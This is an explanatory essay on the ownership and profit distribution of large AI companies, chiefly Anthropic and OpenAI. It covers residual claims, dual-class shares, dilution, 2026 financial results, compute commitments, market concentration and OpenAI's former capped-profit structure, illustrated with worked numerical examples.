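# Who owns AI companies with very large revenues, and who receives the gains

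## What does it mean to own a company, and who gets paid?

A company's owners are the people or institutions with a right to its profits and a right to direct it. In most large companies, the shareholders hold both rights in proportion to their shares. Two of the leading AI companies are exceptions. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, trustees with no financial stake in the company elect most of the directors. The founders of both companies expected AI to become very powerful and did not want investors alone to decide what to do with it.

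Anthropic (2026) reported receiving about $91.6 billion in November 2026 from its first sale of shares to the public. Who gains from a company of that size depends on a few legal and financial terms, which are easiest to understand by tracing where the money goes.

### One dollar of revenue

The legal scholar Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, describes a firm as the common party to many contracts with its suppliers, employees, lenders and customers. He calls these groups the firm's patrons.

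Suppose a customer pays an AI company one dollar. In this invented example, suppliers receive 50 cents, mostly for computing power, staff receive 20 cents in wages, and lenders receive 5 cents in interest. That leaves 25 cents of profit before tax. The government takes 5 cents in tax, leaving 20. The directors might reinvest 15 cents in research or new data centres and pay the last 5 to shareholders through dividends or share buybacks. The reinvested 15 cents still belong to the shareholders in economic terms, because they own the company, which is worth more than before if the investment was a good one.

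The right to those 20 cents is called the residual claim. It covers whatever remains after the company has paid its suppliers, staff, lenders and taxes, and any other claim of a fixed or capped amount. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) defines the holders of this claim by the risk they carry. They bear the difference between what comes in and what the company has promised to pay out, while everyone else has a promised payment or one tied to a specific measure of performance.

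That difference can move much faster than revenue. If the company's promised payments stay at 75 cents and revenue rises by a tenth, to $1.10, profit before tax rises 40%, from 25 cents to 35. If revenue drops to 70 cents, the owners bear a 5-cent loss, although limited liability means they can lose no more than they put in. A real AI company's computing bill grows with use, so the effect is weaker than in this example, but profit still moves faster than revenue. The residual claim therefore matters a great deal in a company that might become enormous, because people with promised payments get what the contract says, and growth beyond that goes to the owners and the tax authority.

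Investors need not hold this claim. Hundreds of banks once bought the Visa card system from Bank of America because they feared that it would exploit them, and farmers in many countries own the firms that market their crops. Hansmann argues that investors are the usual owners because people who supply long-term capital are unusually exposed. A company that runs on borrowed money can take risks with it, keep the gains and leave the lenders with the losses. Making the suppliers of capital the owners removes this motive. More generally, Hansmann holds that ownership tends to go to whichever group of patrons makes the total cost lowest, counting both the cost of ownership for that group and the cost of contracting with everybody else. This total leaves out costs to people who don't deal with the firm, such as someone who loses a job because another employer bought the firm's product.

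### Revenue, profit and market value

Revenue is what customers pay, and profit is what remains after costs. Market value is the total price of the company's shares, and it depends on how much money buyers expect to be left for shareholders, after everyone else is paid, over the rest of the company's life.

These three figures are very far apart for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. That is a profit of about $1.8 billion, before some costs are counted. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that a block of 846.8 million shares was about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in total. At the $83 a share that the public paid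 in November, all the shares together were worth about $1.4 trillion, or nearly 200 times a year's profit at the third-quarter rate.

Reported profit can also mislead. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out but reported a loss of around $80 billion. Mowshowitz traces the loss to notes, a kind of debt, that were to convert into Anthropic shares. As the shares rose, so did the value of what the company owed the noteholders, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss.

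This is also how an owner gets rich before the company makes a profit. Take a company that will earn nothing for five years and then $10 billion a year indefinitely. An investor who wants a 10% annual return would pay $100 billion for it at the end of year five, or about $62 billion today. A founder with a tenth of the shares therefore has stock worth $6.2 billion before the company has earned anything. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth nearly $20 billion at $83 a share. Mowshowitz takes the company's filing to mean that it will pay no dividends, so the co-founders can turn their stakes into cash only by selling shares or borrowing against them. If the expected profits never arrive, the loss falls on whoever holds the shares at that point, who may not be the founders.

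### Votes and profits

Ownership consists of two kinds of rights that can be held separately. A cash-flow right entitles its holder to a share of the company's profits, or of the proceeds when someone buys it. A control right entitles its holder to vote on company decisions or choose its directors. Even full control rights are fairly limited in a large company. Shareholders elect the board and vote on mergers, but as FindLaw notes, they do not manage the business day to day or set anyone's pay.

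Hansmann gives the standard reason for keeping the two rights together. People who control a firm but have no claim on its earnings have little incentive to make those earnings large. Fama and Jensen observe that big organisations routinely separate the two rights and survive. They explain that these organisations also divide up decisions, so that managers propose and carry them out while somebody else, usually a board, approves and monitors them. On that view, the board protects the residual claimants because it can refuse the managers, which makes the right to choose directors the most important control right.

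Companies separate votes from profits by issuing more than one class of shares, each with its own voting and profit rights. For example, suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder holds 100 Class B shares with ten votes each, and the public holds 900 Class A shares with one vote each. Every share earns the same dividend, so the founder has about 53% of the votes but receives 10% of the dividends.

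| | Shares | Share of profits | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 52.6% |
| Public | 900 | 90% | 900 | 47.4% |

If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one, the founder keeps a majority of the votes with any stake above one eleventh, or about 9.1%. With twenty votes a share, the threshold is about 4.8%. If the public's shares carry no votes, the founder keeps a majority with any stake, however small.

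The Wallenberg family's holding company had about 95% of the votes in the Swedish appliance maker Electrolux but less than 7% of the equity, according to *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000). For *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019), Bebchuk and Kastiel read the governance documents of American companies with two or more share classes and found that a substantial majority let the controller keep a lock on control with less than 10% of the equity. The two founders of Snap, which owns Snapchat, each had about 18% after its public offering and could have sold down to 1.4% each without losing control. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one share class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

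The worry is about what a controller with a small stake will choose. Write α for the controller's fraction of the cash-flow rights. Bebchuk and colleagues compare a project X, which carries some private benefit for the controller (a contract for a relative's firm, say), with a project Y that carries less of it or none. If V is the total value of a project and ΔB is the extra private benefit from X, the controller picks X even though Y is worth more whenever

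V(Y) − V(X) < ((1 − α) / α) × ΔB.

Suppose project X is worth $100 million, of which $3 million is a private benefit to the controller, and project Y is worth $120 million with no private benefit. A controller with half the equity picks Y, because it gives them $60 million and X gives them $51.5 million (half of 97, plus 3). A controller with a tenth of the equity gets $12.7 million from X and $12 million from Y, so they pick X, even though it is worth $20 million less in total. With a 50% stake, the controller picks Y if it is worth at least 3% more than X, but with a 10% stake, Y has to be worth at least 27% more.

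This model leaves out reputation, the courts and anything a founder with a long horizon might do better than impatient shareholders. Share prices don't show the damage one might expect from the model. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. But investors are most willing to grant extra votes to founders whose companies they most want to own, so the figures don't show whether the votes helped. The private benefit of control also isn't always money. A founder might want control in order to turn down a profitable product that seems dangerous. The same inequality describes that case, and whether the founder's control is good for outsiders depends on the founder.

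### Dilution

A shareholder's percentage also shrinks whenever the company issues new shares. Suppose a company is worth $1,000 and you own 10 of its 100 shares, each worth $10. If the company issues 25 more, your stake falls from 10% to 8%, because you now own 10 of 125 shares. The effect on your wealth depends on the price at which the company sells the new shares.

| Price of the 25 new shares | Company's value afterwards | Value of your 10 shares |
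|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1,250 | $100 |
| $5 | $1,125 | $90 |
| Nothing (a grant to staff) | $1,000 | $80 |

When a company sells new shares at a fair price, you own a smaller percentage of a more valuable company, so your stake keeps its value but carries less voting power. If the price is too low, some of your stake's value passes to the new shareholders. Granting shares to staff also transfers value this way, but the grant may make up for that cost if it keeps people the company needs.

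Anthropic's offering shows the difference between a company issuing new shares and shareholders selling existing ones. By Anthropic's account, it issued about 1.10 billion new shares to the public and another 313 million to business partners including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all at $83. The new shares raised about $117.6 billion for the company before fees and, on the rough count of 17 billion shares, cut every existing holder's percentage by about a twelfth. Existing shareholders sold a further 23.6 million shares in the same offering. Those sales diluted nobody, and the proceeds of about $2 billion went to the sellers.

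Some dilution comes from shares the company had already promised to others when an investor bought in. Staff hold options to buy shares, and a lender or supplier may hold a warrant, which is a right to get shares later on terms agreed in advance. The fully diluted share count is the number of shares that would exist if holders exercised every option and warrant and converted every convertible claim. If your company with 100 shares had also promised 15 to staff and 10 to a supplier, your 10% stake would be 8% on a fully diluted basis. Announcements about stakes in AI companies often leave out which share count they use.

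### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

A nonprofit may earn a profit, but it may not hand that profit to the people who control it, a rule Hansmann calls the nondistribution constraint. It can pay reasonable salaries but must keep the rest for its stated purpose. Since those in control have no right to the earnings, he describes nonprofits as ownerless, or as owning themselves. He argues that customers who cannot judge what they are buying, as with a college education, may trust a nonprofit more because it has less reason to cheat them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) objects that students can now learn plenty about universities from rankings, and that dentists mostly work for profit even though their patients can judge very little. The constraint does not apply to businesses that a nonprofit controls. Eldar and Orberg note that foundations control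 Novo Nordisk and Ikea, and such businesses can pay their other shareholders freely. If a charity controls a company but owns a quarter of its shares, the charity receives $25 of every $100 the company distributes, and private investors receive $75.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance that purpose, the shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must aim at long-term value for the stockholders as residual claimants. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, report that a Delaware court explained in July 2026 that PBC directors need not take the highest price when control of the company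 changes hands. PBC directors may therefore accept lower returns for shareholders, but shareholders still hold the whole residual claim. A PBC also puts no limit on what an investor can make, as Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* noted when OpenAI announced its move to this form.

### Who can change the arrangement

Any of these structures lasts only as long as the people with the power to amend it leave it in place. Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped to draft the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board, and they wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a large enough majority of stockholders could alter it without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The table gives the same three facts about the general form of each structure that AI companies use or that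 others have urged them to adopt.

| Structure | Who holds the residual claim | Who chooses the directors | Who can change the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | Shareholders, in proportion to their shares | Shareholders, one vote per share | The board and a majority of shareholders |
| Founder control | All shareholders, in proportion to their shares | The founders, through extra votes | The founders |
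| Capped returns | Investors up to the cap, then whoever the terms name, such as a nonprofit | Whoever controls the company; the cap itself gives no votes | The company and its investors, by renegotiating |
| Nonprofit control | All shareholders; the nonprofit only for the shares it owns | The nonprofit | The nonprofit's board, under the eye of state attorneys general |
| Trust with special shares | The ordinary shareholders; the trust has little or no claim | The trustees for a majority of seats, shareholders for the rest | Trustees and stockholders together, or a large enough stockholder vote alone |
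| Advance commitment to share profits | Shareholders, less the promised share once profits pass a threshold | The same people as before | The board, unless a binding contract gives someone else a say |
| Gifts of stock | The recipient, for the shares given | Whoever holds the votes, often still the donor | The donor until the transfer; afterwards the recipient decides what to do with the shares |
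| Public ownership | The government or a public wealth fund, for the shares it holds | Shareholders, with the government voting its shares if they carry votes | The legislature |

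## How much AI revenue reaches the owners?

Each of these structures divides up a residual claim, which pays nothing unless the company earns more than it spends. Anthropic and OpenAI each take in more than $3 billion a month, but neither made an operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. Operating profit is revenue minus the cost of running the business, before interest, tax and changes in the value of the company's financial obligations.

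### The latest results

Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus, as amended on 2 November 2026, which Rijo (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. They are slightly better than the preliminary figures the press reported in October. OpenAI's figures come from documents for investors, as Dina (2026) explains in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The adjusted figures exclude stock-based pay and, at Anthropic, the cost of matching employees' donations to charity.

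| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of about $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted margin | 15% | −109% |
| Result with those costs included | Loss of $0.57 billion | Loss of about $13.5 billion |

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It says it swung to a loss in the third quarter mainly because of $5.0 billion of computing power rented on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays on long ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for the donations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, adds that price cuts and discounts reduced the quarter's revenue growth by about $600 million. That is slightly more than the operating loss,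 so Anthropic would have roughly broken even at the old prices if customers had used as much, though they would probably have used less.

OpenAI's stock pay came to $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界 that cites the Wall Street Journal. That is 26 cents for every dollar of revenue, and paying in stock dilutes the existing owners.

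The two companies' revenues are only roughly comparable because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer pays $100 through a partner that keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, while OpenAI's gives $80 of revenue. The profit is the same, but the margin looks lower under Anthropic's method.

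Companies also quote "run-rate" revenue, which scales revenue from a recent short period up to a full year. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* gives Anthropic's run rate in May 2026 as more than $47 billion. Its recorded revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion.

A company's loss is also different from the cash it uses. Paying employees in stock lowers profit without using cash, while buying a data centre uses cash immediately but lowers profit over several years. Mowshowitz calculates from the October prospectus that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

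OpenAI has needed its investors' money much more. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reported from the company's audited accounts that it lost about $38.5 billion in 2025. Part of that loss was an accounting effect of OpenAI's change of legal form. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the same accounts, gives an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion. OpenAI ended 2025 with roughly $25 billion in cash and raised $122 billion early in 2026. If the whole adjusted loss used cash, the $122 billion would last a little under three years at the third-quarter rate.

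### Compute commitments

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has ever earned. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the schedule from the prospectus as amended on 10 November. The purchase and lease commitments total $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

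At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would bring in $67.8 billion a year, slightly less than its commitments for the next twelve months. It can still pay them because it had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line, and has since added the proceeds of November's share sale. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), $12.5 billion of those proceeds replaced financing that Google and the chip maker AMD had already promised. Later years will be harder, as the commitments average about $106 billion a year through 2030. Compute and infrastructure took 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026. To keep that share at 55% while spending $106 billion a year, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $193 billion, nearly three times its third-quarter pace.

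Such a commitment buys useful capacity, so it hurts the owners only if that capacity earns less than it costs. How much it can hurt them depends on whether Anthropic can get out of it. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Anthropic must pay three cloud companies a minimum amount even if it leaves the capacity idle. Google's minimum is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110.0 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are worth as much as $120.5 billion, but Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, notes that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

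Anthropic's customers have promised to pay it much less than it has promised to spend. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that in June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, a little over 1% of its spending commitments. Usage-based fees from businesses made up about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and many of those customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

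Suppliers can also earn interest on what Anthropic owes them. Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and offers to finance up to $42 billion of the rent at 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic financed $1 billion of rent this way and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe $1.54 billion, with interest compounded annually. Broadcom would have a claim to the full amount before shareholders received anything.

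### Profits at the suppliers

The companies that sell chips and computing power are already very profitable. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, reported net income of $31.9 billion on revenue of $57.0 billion for the three months to October 2025. That profit is nearly twice Anthropic's revenue a year later, in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's cloud division reported operating income of $11.4 billion on revenue of $33.0 billion for the three months to September 2025, although it also sells a lot of computing unrelated to AI. SpaceX made its first profit as a public company in the third quarter of 2026, which Parekh (2026) credits to its AI business in *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit*. Anthropic expects to be paying SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month by December.

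OpenAI's 2025 accounts show that it paid one supplier, Microsoft, $17.2 billion that year, or about $1.32 for every dollar it received from customers. Microsoft has to build and power data centres out of this revenue, so its profit from the payments was smaller.

OpenAI could spend more than its revenue because investors covered the difference. Some of the suppliers' profit therefore comes from investors betting on future AI profits, and would shrink if they stopped investing. Several suppliers also own shares in their customers, and gains on those shares can inflate the suppliers' reported earnings. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic stock by about $50.5 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which quotes Amazon's quarterly report. That gain reflected the prices investors had paid for Anthropic's shares, rather than Amazon's sales of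 computing.

### How the surplus gets divided

The surplus from AI is its value to customers minus the real cost of providing it. Suppose a customer's use of a model is worth $100. Suppliers spend $10 to provide the chips, buildings and electricity, and the model maker's staff would do the work for as little as $10. That leaves a surplus of $80. In the first row of the table, the model maker charges the customer $50, pays suppliers $25 and pays staff $10. Each later row changes one of those prices.

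| Situation | Customer | Model maker | Suppliers | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50 | $15 | $15 | $0 |
| A rival has a similar model, so the price falls to $36 | $64 | $1 | $15 | $0 |
| Chips are scarce, so the compute bill rises to $38 | $50 | $2 | $28 | $0 |
| Skilled staff are scarce, so their pay rises to $22 | $50 | $3 | $15 | $12 |
| The model maker has no rival and charges $90 | $10 | $55 | $15 | $0 |

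The technology is equally valuable in every row, but the model maker's profit ranges from $1 to $55. A profit cap or a charity's stake in a model maker affects only that profit, not the gains that have already gone to customers, suppliers or staff.

Competition is currently pushing prices down. Dina cites a Bloomberg report that attributes OpenAI's faster growth partly to "aggressive price cuts". Anthropic's biggest customers also have some bargaining power. Rijo reports that about 250 of them had each spent more than $10 million over the previous year, and companies of that size can afford to test rival models. Anthropic offers lower prices to customers who commit to several years of minimum spending, trading some of its margin for more predictable revenue.

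Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the makers of closed models can charge. If an open model costs $4 to run on a task and a closed model's better answer is worth $3 more, nobody should pay more than $7 for the closed one. The limit is fairly tight for routine work, which open models can already do. It is looser where a small improvement is worth a lot, because the best open models trail the best closed ones.

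When chips are scarce, more of AI companies' revenue goes to their suppliers. Anthropic could have avoided the high price of short-term compute by ordering more capacity earlier, but it would have risked buying more than it needed. Every model maker faces this choice while capacity is tight. Once chips are plentiful, suppliers will have to compete for customers, and long contracts signed during the shortage may look expensive.

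### Is AI a natural monopoly?

An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more can. Large fixed costs are the usual reason. Suppose that training a model costs F and that each unit of use costs c to serve. If n identical companies each train a model and split a market of Q units between them, the average cost per unit is

c + nF / Q.

Suppose training costs $10 billion, each unit costs $1 to serve, and customers want 10 billion units. One company could supply them at $2 a unit, while two companies that each pay for training would need $3. If demand grows to 100 billion units, the averages fall to $1.10 and $1.20, so a second company adds only 9% to the cost instead of 50%. But if training costs also rise tenfold, the averages return to $2 and $3. How much a second company adds to the cost therefore depends largely on whether training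 costs keep growing as fast as the market.

Most of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to things other than serving customers, chiefly developing models. Kahn reports that serving customers cost the company $2.4 billion, about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Its total compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

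*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) gives further reasons to expect concentration. A company that already owns a cloud platform and popular software can reserve scarce chips for itself, spread its costs over many products and offer its own model to existing customers. New companies may then have to rent computing power from a competitor, and their customers may find it costly to switch.

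Profits could last even longer if a company's AI speeds up the company's own research, because a small lead might then grow into one that nobody can close. Mowshowitz reads this as Anthropic's core business plan, and the amended prospectus warns that the company may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI. But the lead grows only if the leader's research speeds up more than its rivals' does. If they all have similar tools, or can copy one another's methods within months, everyone progresses faster and the leader gains little.

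The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib disagree in *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*. The market's recent history supports them well. OpenAI had higher quarterly revenue than Anthropic until the second quarter of 2026, and both now face strong rivals. Marciniak, who worries about concentration, accepts that lower running costs, smaller models, open weights and rented cloud capacity all make it easier for new companies to enter the market. A model that is the best in the world for only a few months also has little time to earn back its training cost.

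Having few sellers doesn't guarantee high profits, as the markets for I-beams and aircraft seats show. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and each unit costs $1 to serve. If both charge $2, either could win the whole market by cutting its price to $1.90. The other would then cut to $1.80, and so on until the price is close to $1. At that price, neither recovers its training costs. Companies can avoid this if their models differ in ways customers care about, or if limited capacity stops them from taking each other's business.

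Marciniak also recalls the telecoms boom of the 1990s. Capital spending by listed American telecoms companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller companies failed. Internet traffic kept growing, and later businesses used the fibre networks that the failed companies' investors had paid for. AI chips lose their value faster than fibre does, so the next owners would get less value from them. But much of today's spending comes from companies with large profits from other businesses, which can survive a bad investment.

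On present evidence, a single permanent winner looks unlikely unless AI self-improvement strongly favours the leader. It is much less clear whether three or four model makers can all earn high profits. Anthropic's 15% adjusted margin suggests this is possible, but that is one quarter at one company, and the margin was down from 19% the quarter before.

### Larger firms and the labour share

The companies that use AI may gain more from it than those that make it. Babina and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Marciniak, found that American firms that invested more in AI had faster growth in sales, employment and market value. The gains went mostly to larger firms, and industries with more AI investment also became more concentrated. These results come from the 2010s, so they reflect earlier kinds of AI than today's language models. Concentration may also partly explain the AI investment, since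 firms that already dominate an industry can afford more AI.

Employees don't automatically share in a productivity gain. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that with AI help they solved 15% more problems per hour on average. At unchanged wages, that cuts the employer's labour cost per problem by about 13%. The employer can keep the saving or use it to raise wages or cut prices. The study covers one firm, so it cannot show which of these happens across the economy. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI writing and image tools lost work and earnings after those tools appeared. Their clients could get some of the same work for less.

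Workers receive a smaller share of American income than they did in 2000. Automation can shift income towards owners. In models by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), which Marciniak cites, it raises returns to wealth while wages at the lower end stagnate.

Economists can't tell from the decline in labour's share alone how much of it AI caused. Much of it happened before today's language models existed, and economists have blamed trade, weaker unions, the growth of dominant firms and older kinds of automation. They also often measure the labour share against gross domestic income, which includes depreciation, the value that buildings and equipment lose each year. A boom in data centres full of short-lived chips can therefore lower labour's share without making any owner richer. Self-employed people's earnings also complicate the measure because they don't count as employee pay. To isolate AI's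 effect, researchers would need to compare similar firms or occupations that adopted it at different times, and find out where the displaced workers went.

Even if AI caused part of the fall, the money may not have gone to AI companies. If a bank uses a cheap model to do work it once paid 1,000 people to do, most of the savings go to the bank's shareholders, or to its customers if other banks do the same.

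## How does a cap on investors' returns work, and why did OpenAI drop it?

From 2019 until October 2025, OpenAI limited what its investors and employees could make and promised everything above those limits to its nonprofit. It was trying to settle in advance who would get the profits if it became enormously successful. OpenAI was still losing money when it removed the limits, so there was never a profit to divide under them. Many of the terms came out in court in 2026, which makes it possible to estimate roughly what the nonprofit gave up.

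### The 2019 partnership

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with no shares to sell. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. OpenAI (2019) said it knew of no legal form that would let it raise the money and still put its mission first. It had therefore created a "capped-profit" partnership called OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit controlled. Investors and employees became limited partners with a right to profits up to a cap, and the nonprofit owned any profits above it.

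The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion. OpenAI justified the number by the risk. If it had a 2% chance of paying investors 100 times their money and would otherwise pay nothing, they could expect only twice their money on average.

A 100-fold cap is still a very loose limit. Suppose an investor pays $30 million for 1% of a company worth $3 billion. If the investor still owns 1% as the company grows, the cap has no effect until the company is worth $300 billion. In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found in the court files, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted that OpenAI's cap was either "terribly constraining" or "terribly altruistic".

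Later investors took less risk and got lower caps, which OpenAI negotiated with each investor individually. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in July 2019 and was not part of the round with the 100-fold cap, Fortune (2019) reported. By 2021, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. Microsoft's terms fit that description, since it had invested $13 billion by early 2023 and could receive at most $92 billion in return, about seven times as much.

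Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on payouts to investors and staff. But OpenAI warned at the start that it might revise the structure "as the world changes".

### The order of payment

Fortune (2023) described the order of payment from documents about Microsoft's largest investment. Siegler, who writes about technology companies, adds the share of profits that Microsoft would take after it had recovered its money. Together they give roughly this sequence:

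1. "First close partners", who may have been OpenAI's earliest investors, got back the money they had put in.
2. Microsoft took 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion.
3. Microsoft then took 49% of profits until it reached its cap.
4. The other holders of capped claims collected up to their own limits.
5. The nonprofit received everything after that.

Microsoft would have recovered its $13 billion once OpenAI had made about $17 billion of profit. If Microsoft had then received 49% of profit until it reached the $92 billion cap, OpenAI would have had to make a further $161 billion.

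The total of all the caps became public when Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company for abandoning its nonprofit purpose. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports testimony for Musk by David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, that the capped claims under the 2023 agreement came to $275 billion. The nonprofit held one of these claims, capped at $6.08 billion, which was 100 times the $60.8 million at which the agreement valued the intellectual property it had contributed. The nonprofit would therefore get about 2% of the first $275 billion, and Microsoft would get a third.

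Schizer questioned whether Microsoft's contribution was really 15 times as important as the nonprofit's. His comparison leaves out the fifth step, which was supposed to be the nonprofit's main reward. A few days later, Musk's lawyer raised the $92 billion with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who answered that the return could also have been zero or negative.

The cap covered only Microsoft's return on its investment. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports Nadella's testimony that Microsoft also earned money from OpenAI's use of its cloud service, Azure, and from a separate profit share. Hood had expected Azure to be worth far more than any capped return. According to GeekWire, OpenAI committed in 2025 to buying $250 billion of Azure services, although Microsoft has to pay to provide them. A cap on one kind of income does little to limit the total gains of an investor that is also the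 company's main supplier.

### Caps that grew by 20% a year

In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI did not acknowledge the change at the time, but the trial confirmed that it applied to Microsoft's cap. According to GeekWire, the increase appeared in a footnote to a January 2023 memo from Microsoft's president to its board. Luciano-Adams adds that Microsoft's cap would also rise with inflation and the increases would continue until Microsoft had received the full amount. Schizer said the 20% increases applied to investors generally.

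An unpaid claim that grows 20% a year doubles in less than four years. Ignoring inflation, Microsoft's $92 billion would become $229 billion after five annual increases and $570 billion after ten.

The increases also meant that delay made the caps more valuable to investors, rather than less valuable as it would with a fixed cap. To someone who wants a 10% annual return, a fixed $92 billion that arrives in ten years is worth about $35 billion today. With the increases, the claim would be worth about $220 billion today if OpenAI could pay it in full after ten years, and more if it paid in full later.

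The nonprofit's share would now shrink if the caps grew faster than the company's value. Suppose investors and staff have claims of $269 billion (the $275 billion minus the nonprofit's own part) on a company worth $500 billion. If OpenAI paid out its whole value immediately, the nonprofit would get 46%. If it instead paid out after ten years, with the company growing by 15% a year and the claims by 20%, the nonprofit would get only 18%.

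### When does a cap pay more than shares?

In October 2025 the nonprofit exchanged its place in this queue for ordinary stock. A hypothetical case shows what such an exchange does. Let C be the total of everyone else's capped claims, V the total amount the company distributes over its lifetime, and s the nonprofit's share of the stock after the exchange. The nonprofit receives

max(0, V − C) under the cap, and sV with ordinary stock.

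The two are equal when V − C = sV, which gives V = C / (1 − s). If C is $100 billion and s is 26%, V is about $135 billion.

| Lifetime distributions | Nonprofit under the cap | Nonprofit with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
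| $1,000 billion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

If the total is below $135 billion, the nonprofit gets more with stock than under the cap. Above that, it gets all of each extra dollar under the cap but only 26 cents with stock.

OpenAI's actual caps were much larger, so its break-even point was higher. The next table uses the $269 billion figure. It assumes that the 20% increases applied to every claim and that OpenAI paid nothing out in the meantime.

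| Annual increases | Claims of investors and staff | The cap pays the nonprofit more if distributions exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $269 billion | $363 billion |
| Five | $669 billion | $904 billion |
| Ten | $1,665 billion | $2,250 billion |

The formula doesn't account for when the money arrives. A shareholder receives part of every dividend and can sell shares at any time, while a residual claimant has to wait until the company has paid everyone else. At a 10% discount rate, a dollar that arrives in 15 years is worth 24 cents today.

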